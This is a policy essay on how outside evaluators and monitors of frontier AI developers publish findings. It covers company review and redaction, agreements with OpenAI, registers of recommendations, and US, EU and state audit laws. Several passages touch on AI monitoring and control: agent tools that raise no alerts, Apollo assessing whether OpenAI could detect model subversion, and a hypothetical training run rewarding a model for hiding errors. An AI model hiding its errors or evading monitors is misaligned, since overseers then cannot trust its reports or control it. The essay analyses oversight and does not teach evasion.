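Anthropic has some reason to distinguish between old and new evaluators, since a firm that has never handled a developer's secrets is more likely to reveal one by accident or to misunderstand how a model works. But rights to redact secrets and correct facts would address both risks, so these risks don't explain why Anthropic needs to approve the report. The policy also gives the least freedom to the firms with the least bargaining power. METR can turn down bad terms and expect people to notice, but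 a start-up with its first large contract probably can't.

Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, could be an early test. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new evaluator, the company could both pay for the report and approve it. Ending the probation period at a set point, such as after two reports, would at least stop company approval from becoming a permanent requirement.

Evaluators have little to support them in these talks. The White House Accord does not specify how independent reviews should work. The evaluators' open letter, which had more than 200 signatures by October, calls for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation, but it is not binding. The developers are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market flotations, according to Reuters. A critical report published just before a flotation could cost a company far more than it pays for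 the evaluation.

### Three agreements with OpenAI

OpenAI's terms varied widely between June and November 2026.

| | METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot | Apollo's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 26 June | Work from 21 July to 11 August; summary published 22 October | Agreed in November |
| What the public gets | A post with the main results and reasoning | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations |
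| OpenAI's power | To approve the post | To redact sensitive information | To request redactions of confidential information, including evidence |
| Limit on that power | An informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information | None reported | No redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the monitor can say about it | METR described the terms in the post | The researchers could not independently disclose redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

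METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. METR says in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the team would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR says it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review. It could also freely publish anything that depended only on information that was public by then.

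OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR's most reassuring conclusion relied on such information. Partly because of incidents OpenAI had shared, METR judged that the company would probably also detect more worrying behaviour in the model. OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing the opposite conclusion. There is no sign that it would have, but its power to do so makes the favourable conclusion less informative.

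METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight that the public could rely on. It still considered the work an excellent step forward, and argued that both sides could learn from such trials before taking on the friction of a formal arrangement. That is a fair defence of a trial, but a reader who skipped the footnote could easily have mistaken this one for something stronger.

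OpenAI received much more detail from the monitoring pilot than the public did. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted from the public summary, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

The public summary appeared 72 days after the work ended. That is a reasonable time to keep a flaw's technical details private by the standards of software security, but a long time to withhold a general conclusion, which the researchers could probably have stated in a paragraph without helping an attacker.

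UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* explains that the researchers did not intend the pilot to provide full public transparency. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives several purposes for outside assessments, including validating safety claims, protecting against blind spots and increasing transparency. A confidential report can serve the first two well. OpenAI could use all 61 pages to make repairs, regardless of how much the public received.

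Apollo's agreement is the most favourable to readers. Apollo plans one report on what training encourages models to do, and another on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. Both will include the questions Apollo could not assess, according to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes.

OpenAI's promise not to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable will be hard to enforce. An unfavourable finding about an unreleased model nearly always depends on confidential facts, so OpenAI could usually give a legitimate reason for a redaction it wanted anyway. Apollo's right to explain how each redaction affects its conclusions is therefore more useful than that promise. For example, Apollo could write that it found signs of subversion in one training run, but that readers cannot judge how strong those signs are because OpenAI removed the examples.

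The agreement adds a separate step for what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentions that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its errors. Apollo cannot publish this unless it establishes the fact independently, for instance from training records, or OpenAI attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report this and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

This rule guards against errors, because an engineer may misremember or know only some of the facts. It also protects a developer from having casual remarks quoted as official statements. But Apollo may have to reveal what it heard to ask for an attestation, and OpenAI may then be able to work out who said it. After the October dismissals, that could discourage staff from speaking at all. Apollo could reduce the risk by looking for documents first, and by grouping its requests so that no single one reveals a particular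 conversation.

Mowshowitz reports that the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed think the new structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They know OpenAI's internal workings, but they are also in a dispute with it. Their criticism applies more clearly to Transluce, which will not be able to publish results about internal-only models. A reader of Transluce's report could learn that OpenAI's tests work well on its released models without learning whether they work on the more capable models its staff use.

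### What a redaction statement tells readers

Monitors have started to add a redaction summary statement, a sentence near the top of a report that describes what the company removed. METR's Frontier Risk Report states that, except where noted, none of the four companies removed anything that was "important to our conclusions". The report on the Hugging Face attack has a similar statement about OpenAI.

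The monitor has seen both the full and public versions of the report, so readers benefit from a statement that it endorses the public one and believes nothing important has gone unmentioned. Without that statement, a reader who finds a gap may wonder whether the company removed the main evidence.

The reader still has to trust the monitor's view of what is important. A detail that doesn't affect the monitor's conclusion may matter a great deal to someone else. If Tarn removed the names of its three unmonitored tools, the finding would be just as strong, but a customer who depended on one of those tools would lose the fact most useful to them.

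A redaction statement covers only text the company removed from the monitor's report. It does not cover documents the company never handed over, or changes in emphasis the monitor made after hearing the company's comments. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's feedback led to changes in structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, none of which were redactions.

When a report has no statement about redactions, readers may not know whether the company removed nothing, the monitor didn't think to mention it, or the contract forbids the monitor from doing so. If every monitor routinely included the statement, its absence would be a warning. Some internet companies have used "warrant canaries" in this way, regularly publishing notices that they have received no secret government orders. When the notices stop, users can guess that the company has received one. A missing statement is a poor substitute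 for permission to disclose redactions, because readers can only guess what it means.

A good statement would give more detail. Tarn's monitor could write:

> Tarn reviewed this report for five business days. It removed four passages: two that named software tools, one that explained how to avoid an alert and one that identified an employee. It also asked the monitor to replace an exact figure with a range. None of these changes affected a finding, a confidence rating or a severity rating. The monitor rejected Tarn's request to remove the number of late reviews.

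The last sentence may be the most valuable, because it shows that Tarn asked for more than it got. Instead of removing exact figures and quotations entirely, the monitor can often give a range, combine several cases into one total or paraphrase, as long as it marks the change.

A monitor can also judge what a company redacts from its own report. When Anthropic prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by its models in 2025, it showed METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic again shared an unredacted report for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) published reviews of both the 11 February and the 3 March versions.

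METR's review gives readers a second opinion on the redactions, which they don't get when a company redacts the monitor's report. But METR was assessing an argument that Anthropic wrote, so its review was narrower than an investigation in which the monitor chooses its own questions.

### Remedies and what they cost

A contract can set a fixed review period after which silence counts as consent. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has a similar arrangement. By law, an agency normally has no more than 30 days to comment on a draft, and the office does not delay its report for late comments. The final report must also explain any significant changes made in response to the agency's comments. For an AI developer, a review period of five business days would match the illustrative schedule for a release decision, and METR gave the companies a week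 to read its Frontier Risk Report.

If the deadline is short, lawyers will probably cut any passage they are unsure about. A monitor also can't take back a secret after publishing it, whereas a late report can still appear. The contract could therefore give the developer five days to review the summary and longer for the technical appendix. It could also let the developer withhold the details of an unrepaired flaw for up to 90 days after learning of it. Under these terms, the public could have had the main conclusion of the OpenAI pilot within weeks.

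The developer could also be required to justify each redaction by identifying the passage, the harm that publishing it could cause and the date when the reason will no longer apply. A secret about an unreleased model may stop mattering once the model is public, and the monitor could then restore the text. If a long report had 200 redactions and each took 15 minutes to justify, the work would take 50 hours, but it would also discourage cuts nobody can defend. A very specific reason might reveal the secret, so the public list of reasons may have to give only categories, such as "unrepaired flaw" or "personal data".

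If the developer settles disputes over the reason for a redaction, its right to redact has few limits, but if the monitor settles them, the developer may respond by sharing less information. A neutral arbiter could decide instead, such as a retired judge working with a technical expert, both chosen before the work starts. Each side could submit its preferred wording, and the arbiter would have to pick one of the two. This encourages moderate proposals, because an extreme one is likely to lose. The monitor could publish the undisputed parts while it waits for the decision.

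An arbiter adds expense and gives more people access to secrets, and few experts on frontier AI are independent of both sides. For a small report, an arbiter may not be worth the trouble. Arbitration makes more sense when a disputed passage supports a main conclusion, and the contract could limit it to those cases. If the arbiter had to rule within five business days, even a disputed report could come out within the 15 days that the illustrative schedule allows between the draft and the board's vote.

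Another remedy is to send the full version to a regulator, so that someone outside the company can read what is withheld from the public. The public would still be left out, as with the sealed HSBC report, which prosecutors could read but customers could not. A regulator might also store the report badly or have to release it under freedom of information law. The developer may fear that the government will use a frank report against it in court. OpenAI has reason to worry about this, since ITPro reported that California sued it in November 2026 over incidents including the Hugging Face attack. Companies might therefore give monitors less information. A law could bar the regulator from using the report as evidence except in serious cases, but that would also weaken the regulator.

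The easiest remedy is a public notice of delay. If the agreed publication date passes before the company finishes its review, the monitor posts one sentence saying so and giving the date it delivered the report. The notice prevents a report from disappearing unnoticed, without revealing any findings.

Suppose monitors carry out 100 assessments and find a serious problem in 20. If developers block half of those 20 reports, the public sees 90 reports, of which 10, or 11 per cent, describe a serious problem, although the true rate is 20 per cent. With a public notice for each blocked report, people would know that 10 were missing and could ask why.

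A notice could create suspicion even when the delay has an innocent cause, and investors might react badly if the company were about to sell shares. The contract can reduce this risk by fixing the wording in advance and making the notice automatic, so that posting it doesn't amount to an accusation. A monitor with little bargaining power should probably ask for this term first, because it places no burden on the developer if the review finishes on time.

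## Making developers respond to findings

A report that gets through company review and comes out on time can still change nothing. In the Tarn example, the directors read on 28 April 2027 that three of the company's agent tools raise no alerts. Suppose the chair assumes that the head of infrastructure will fix the tools, while the head of infrastructure assumes that the board has accepted the risk. The repair deadline of 7 May then passes with nothing fixed, and nobody outside the company knows.

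Routine administrative rules could prevent this. Tarn's contract with the monitor could name one director who receives every report and must put it on the agenda of the next board meeting. The company would have to accept, partly accept or reject each recommendation in writing within, say, 14 days. Tarn should be free to reject a recommendation, because the monitor may have misjudged the problem or overlooked a cheaper fix, but it should have to give reasons.

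The monitor could also keep a public register, so that an old recommendation doesn't vanish when the next report comes out. Tarn's might look like this on 5 July 2027, with an added recommendation about the agents that contractors run:

| Recommendation | Tarn's reply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the three tools to the monitoring software, or block agents in them, by 7 May | Accepted | Closed. The monitor repeated its test on 11 May and all 12 tools raised an alert |
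| Arrange weekend cover by 31 May | Accepted in part, for Saturdays only | Open. In June staff reviewed nine serious alerts late, all on Sundays |
| Let the monitor test contractors' agents | Rejected, because supplier contracts forbid it | Open. The monitor finds the reason inadequate, since Tarn can renegotiate the contracts |

Only the monitor should be able to close an entry, and only after checking the repair. The evaluators in the OpenAI pilot had not verified the repairs the company reported, so such a register would have listed those findings as open. The second test should also differ slightly from the first. Otherwise Tarn's engineers could satisfy the monitor, perhaps without meaning to, by making the software recognise a particular test agent.

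A register could point attackers to a flaw that the company hasn't fixed. Until it's fixed, the entry could give only the general subject, the severity and the deadline.

A company could go further and promise not to release a model until its board has read and answered the report. This promise is much more contentious than the other rules, and governments have already tried some of those in other industries.

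### How US transport agencies answer accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can't order anyone to act on what its accident investigators find, but federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each of its recommendations in writing within 90 days. The Secretary must adopt the recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse, according to PolicyRisk's *Secretary of Transportation's Responses to Safety Recommendations*. The Secretary must also propose a timetable when accepting a recommendation and give reasons when refusing one.

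The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for recommendations the NTSB marks as urgent, and requires the department's agencies to send regular written updates on every open recommendation. The Secretary also has to report on the progress of recommendations. If that report doesn't arrive, the NTSB notifies Congress, according to FindLaw's text of the same statute.

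The NTSB grades the replies. PHMSA, the agency responsible for pipelines and hazardous materials, keeps a public list, *Aviation Recommendations*, with labels that include "Open Await Response", "Open Acceptable Response" and "Open Unacceptable Response". An agency can meet its 90-day deadline with an empty reply, but the public can still see that the investigators were not satisfied.

By the NTSB's own count, recipients have adopted more than 80 per cent of its recommendations. That is a good record for a body with no power to compel anyone, although some recipients might have made the changes anyway. Adoption can also take decades. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB recommended technology that could stop a train automatically. Congress made such systems compulsory on many lines in 2008, and railways finished installing them in December 2020.

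Replies can also postpone a decision. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that the number of arrivals allowed each hour had contributed to congestion at the airport. In response to the NTSB's recommendation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it was evaluating the number but would decide on any change after an official analysis in 2027, The Air Current reported. That decision may come more than two years after the crash.

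Investigators can publicly show how far a proposed fix falls short of their recommendation. After the Washington crash, the NTSB compared two bills in Congress with its recommendation that aircraft carry equipment showing pilots the traffic around them. By its reading, one bill would require the equipment in all five kinds of airspace the NTSB examined, and the other in none. A monitor could publish a similar comparison between its recommendation and a developer's repair plan.

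AI developers could easily copy the NTSB's deadlines and grades, but the law requires a government department to reply, not Boeing or an airline. If a manufacturer ignores the NTSB, the FAA can turn the recommendation into a rule. If a developer rejects an AI monitor's recommendation, there is usually no regulator that can do the same. A 90-day deadline would also be too long for most findings about a model, because the developer may have replaced the model by then.

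### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires audited companies to reply to the findings. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative. For either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a time frame for them.

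The platform then has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that describes how it will carry out the recommendations, or justifies not doing so and sets out any alternative measures. It sends both reports to the European Commission and a national regulator, and must publish them, with confidential material removed, within three months of receiving the audit. This is much stricter than the original Facebook order, which didn't require the company to answer its assessor or publish anything.

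The first round was still slow. The first 19 services' duties began in late August 2023, and their audits became public in late November 2024. By then, some of the conduct the audits covered was 15 months old. The platforms' first assessments of the risks they pose, from summer 2023, came out at the same time. The second round followed a year later on the same timetable.

Auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on some duties, partly because the Commission had already opened formal investigations into the same matters at several platforms. Audit firms have good reason not to pre-empt a regulator, but as a result readers sometimes got no opinion on the questions where a company's compliance was most in doubt.

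Some of the duties are also vague. Platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", for example to elections or children's well-being, but nobody has settled how much reduction is enough. The auditors therefore often used definitions and benchmarks that the platform supplied, much as PwC tested the controls that Facebook's managers chose. Auditors of AI developers would face the same difficulty with a phrase like "acceptable risk".

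The audits have had little visible effect on enforcement. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X, partly over its misleading verification badges. But it had opened that case in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audits were finished. The audits may still have prompted less visible fixes inside the companies, and they give the Commission a written promise to judge a platform against later. The requirement to reply within one month is probably the part most worth copying.

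### What AI law requires

AI developers face few comparable duties. The table shows the position as of December 2026, including one bill and two voluntary arrangements. "Framework" here means a developer's published safety framework.

| Law or agreement | Who checks, and how often | Who receives the report, and when | What the public sees | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | An independent third party, every year | The developer; then a state agency and the attorney general, within 30 days, with redactions | A summary and the redacted report, within 30 days | Possible penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking the framework; no duty to answer recommendations |
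| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | State-certified verifiers, if a developer chooses to use one; a state registry of auditors | No compulsory audit report | No compulsory audit report | No compulsory response |
| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | No outside audit | – | The developer's own disclosures | Penalties for breaking the Act, but no audit to reveal a breach |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Independent evaluators test models before release, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office, normally by the release date, as part of the developer's report | Summaries, where they help others to assess or reduce the risks | The developer promises to go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable |
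| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (federal bill) | An independent third party, every year | The developer; then federal officials and participating states, within 30 days | A summary and the redacted report, within 30 days | Recommendations, but no duty to answer them |
| FRONTIER Act, verification (federal bill) | A licensed verifier, at least every six months | The Commerce Department and the developer, simultaneously | A summary and the redacted report, within 30 days | A reply in 14 days and the verifier's opinion of it 7 days later; emergency orders for imminent danger |
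| White House Accord (voluntary) | An outside auditor or evaluator, at no set interval | A committee of the board, by no set date | Left to the companies | Left to the companies |

Illinois has gone further than any other American state by requiring independent audits, which neither California nor New York does, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The Illinois House approved the bill 110 to 0 in May 2026, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no amendments after the Senate's version.

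That version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the audit to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, recommend improvements, assess the developer's internal controls and sign the report.

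The developer then has 30 days to publish it. Those 30 days begin when the developer receives the report, and the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. If the auditor takes six months, the evidence gets six months older, in addition to how much it ages in any annual audit. The developer's redactions also apply to the copies state officials receive.

The Act does not require the developer to respond to the auditor's recommendations. But if an employee anonymously reports a serious danger, the developer must tell that person every month what it has done about it, and inform its officers and directors at least quarterly. Legislators could extend this duty to auditors' recommendations with a short amendment.

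An unfavorable audit could still have consequences for the developer. A developer that breaks its own framework can be penalized, so an auditor who documents a breach has done much of the attorney general's work of building a case. The risk of a penalty may encourage developers to write weak frameworks that are hard to break.

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813*. Its scheme for independent verification organisations is voluntary, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's office explained, and the state has until 1 January 2028 to certify them. CIO Dive reported that the auditors' registry under AB 1405 comes with standards for independence and transparency. Both could improve the supply of trustworthy monitors, but developers can still choose not to have one.

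**The EU code.** The code of practice is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders test a model for each systemic risk. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and can't find a suitable evaluator. Because evaluators are scarce, the second exception could matter a great deal. Meta declined to sign the code, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, and the Commission can fine them for violations.

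The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, has the most detailed rules on responding to findings. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks, much as in Illinois. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, favors separating the two reviews because a company can follow an inadequate policy perfectly.

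The verifier would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it before officials saw it. Within 14 days the developer would have to describe how it was carrying out the recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those plans were adequate. By day 30 the developer would have to send that opinion to the department.

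If the verifier learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. The department could also order an extra assessment to check whether repairs had worked. A developer that failed to reply would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The bill has three gaps, though. It penalises a developer for not replying, but not for replying with a poor plan. No executive or director of the developer has to sign the reply, although the verifier's lead partner has to sign both the report and the opinion on the reply. The public would see the redacted report, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish the reply or the verifier's opinion of it, so customers might read that a safeguard was failing and never learn that the verifier considered the repair inadequate. Adding both documents to the 30-day publication would close this last gap with almost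 no extra work.

It would also take time to work. The department would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, who would have up to six months to report. If the bill became law on the last day of 2026 and the department issued a licence as soon as its rules were due, the first compulsory report might not arrive until the end of 2028.

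In September 2026 the bill was still in committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach the House floor in December. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own obligations on developers in matters such as frontier AI audits. Congress could therefore replace the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

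The most useful term of the White House Accord sends the outside evaluator's reports to a committee of the company's board. The committee is senior enough to overrule the team planning a launch. Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act sends findings to anyone with that authority. But the Accord sets no deadline for the committee to reply, and a company that ignores its evaluator breaks no law. The six signatories could add a deadline and a public register without waiting for Congress.

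### Should a release wait for the report?

None of the laws in the table stops a developer from releasing a model before an outside monitor has reported. The EU code comes closest, but the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing of the most powerful models before they reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

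The main safety argument for a release condition is that, before release, the developer can still fix a fault easily and keep the model away from people who would misuse it. Afterwards, customers depend on the model, and if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), it can't take them back. A release condition also gives the developer a reason to hand over evidence promptly, because delays would postpone the launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 although AISI had been unable to test the final safeguards properly. Under a release condition, OpenAI would have had to wait for that test.

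Waiting costs money and postpones any benefits from the model. Suppose a four-week delay costs a developer $200 million. If the report has a 1 per cent chance of preventing a disaster, the wait pays for itself only if the disaster would cost at least $20 billion. For a disaster costing $1 billion, the minimum property damage that the FRONTIER Act counts as catastrophic, the chance would have to be 20 per cent. This calculation leaves out deaths and what users lose while they wait, and no one can estimate the probabilities well. Still, it suggests that a compulsory wait makes more sense for a model that is far more capable than its predecessors than for a minor update.

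Good planning reduces the cost. If the monitor starts early and works while the company prepares the launch, the condition might add only one week, which would cost $50 million on the same assumptions. A 5 per cent chance of preventing the $1 billion disaster would then be enough to justify it.

Companies are reluctant to wait voluntarily because customers may move to a rival that doesn't. A law could bind all the developers in one country, but not their foreign competitors. The FRONTIER Act's supporters have those competitors in mind when they promise, in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, protection "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Their bill relies on emergency powers instead. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model for up to 45 days with a provisional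 order and for 90 days at a time after that.

Unlike conditions on releases, emergency powers cover models that the developer uses internally. A release condition would have done little to stop the attack on Hugging Face, because nearly all the agents ran on an unreleased model. But an emergency order requires the Secretary to find that disaster is close, and a monitor's doubts before a launch will rarely be enough to show that.

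A release condition would also put the monitor under great pressure from the developer. With $50 million at stake each week, the developer would have strong reasons to argue over wording, press for a quick answer and choose a more lenient monitor next time. But under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the failure and recommended a suitable repair. The verifier's safest course would therefore be to warn about everything. If every warning also stopped a release, developers would soon demand weaker rules.

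Inconclusive reports are especially hard to handle. If a release can go ahead after one, a developer can gain by withholding evidence, but if it can't, a slow or badly staffed monitor can hold up a safe model indefinitely. Such reports may be common, because the tests are immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework for relying on evaluation methods that do not yet exist, both for its audits and for a rule that would make government purchases depend on them.

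A more modest rule would require the developer to wait for the monitor's report before release, but the report wouldn't have to be favourable. The directors would have to read the findings and answer each recommendation in writing before they voted, but the decision would still be theirs. Monitoring committees in clinical trials have the same advisory role. The monitor would be under less pressure because it couldn't block the release by itself. Directors who went ahead against its advice would leave a signed record of their reasons.

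The rule would need a time limit. If the monitor missed its agreed date through its own fault, the developer could go ahead on the basis of the findings it had. If the developer had supplied its data late, the date would move later by the same number of days, so stalling would only delay its own launch. A determined board could still read a damning report, write a few paragraphs in reply and release the model the same afternoon. For the most dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with biological weapons, it would be reasonable to let a regulator block the release.
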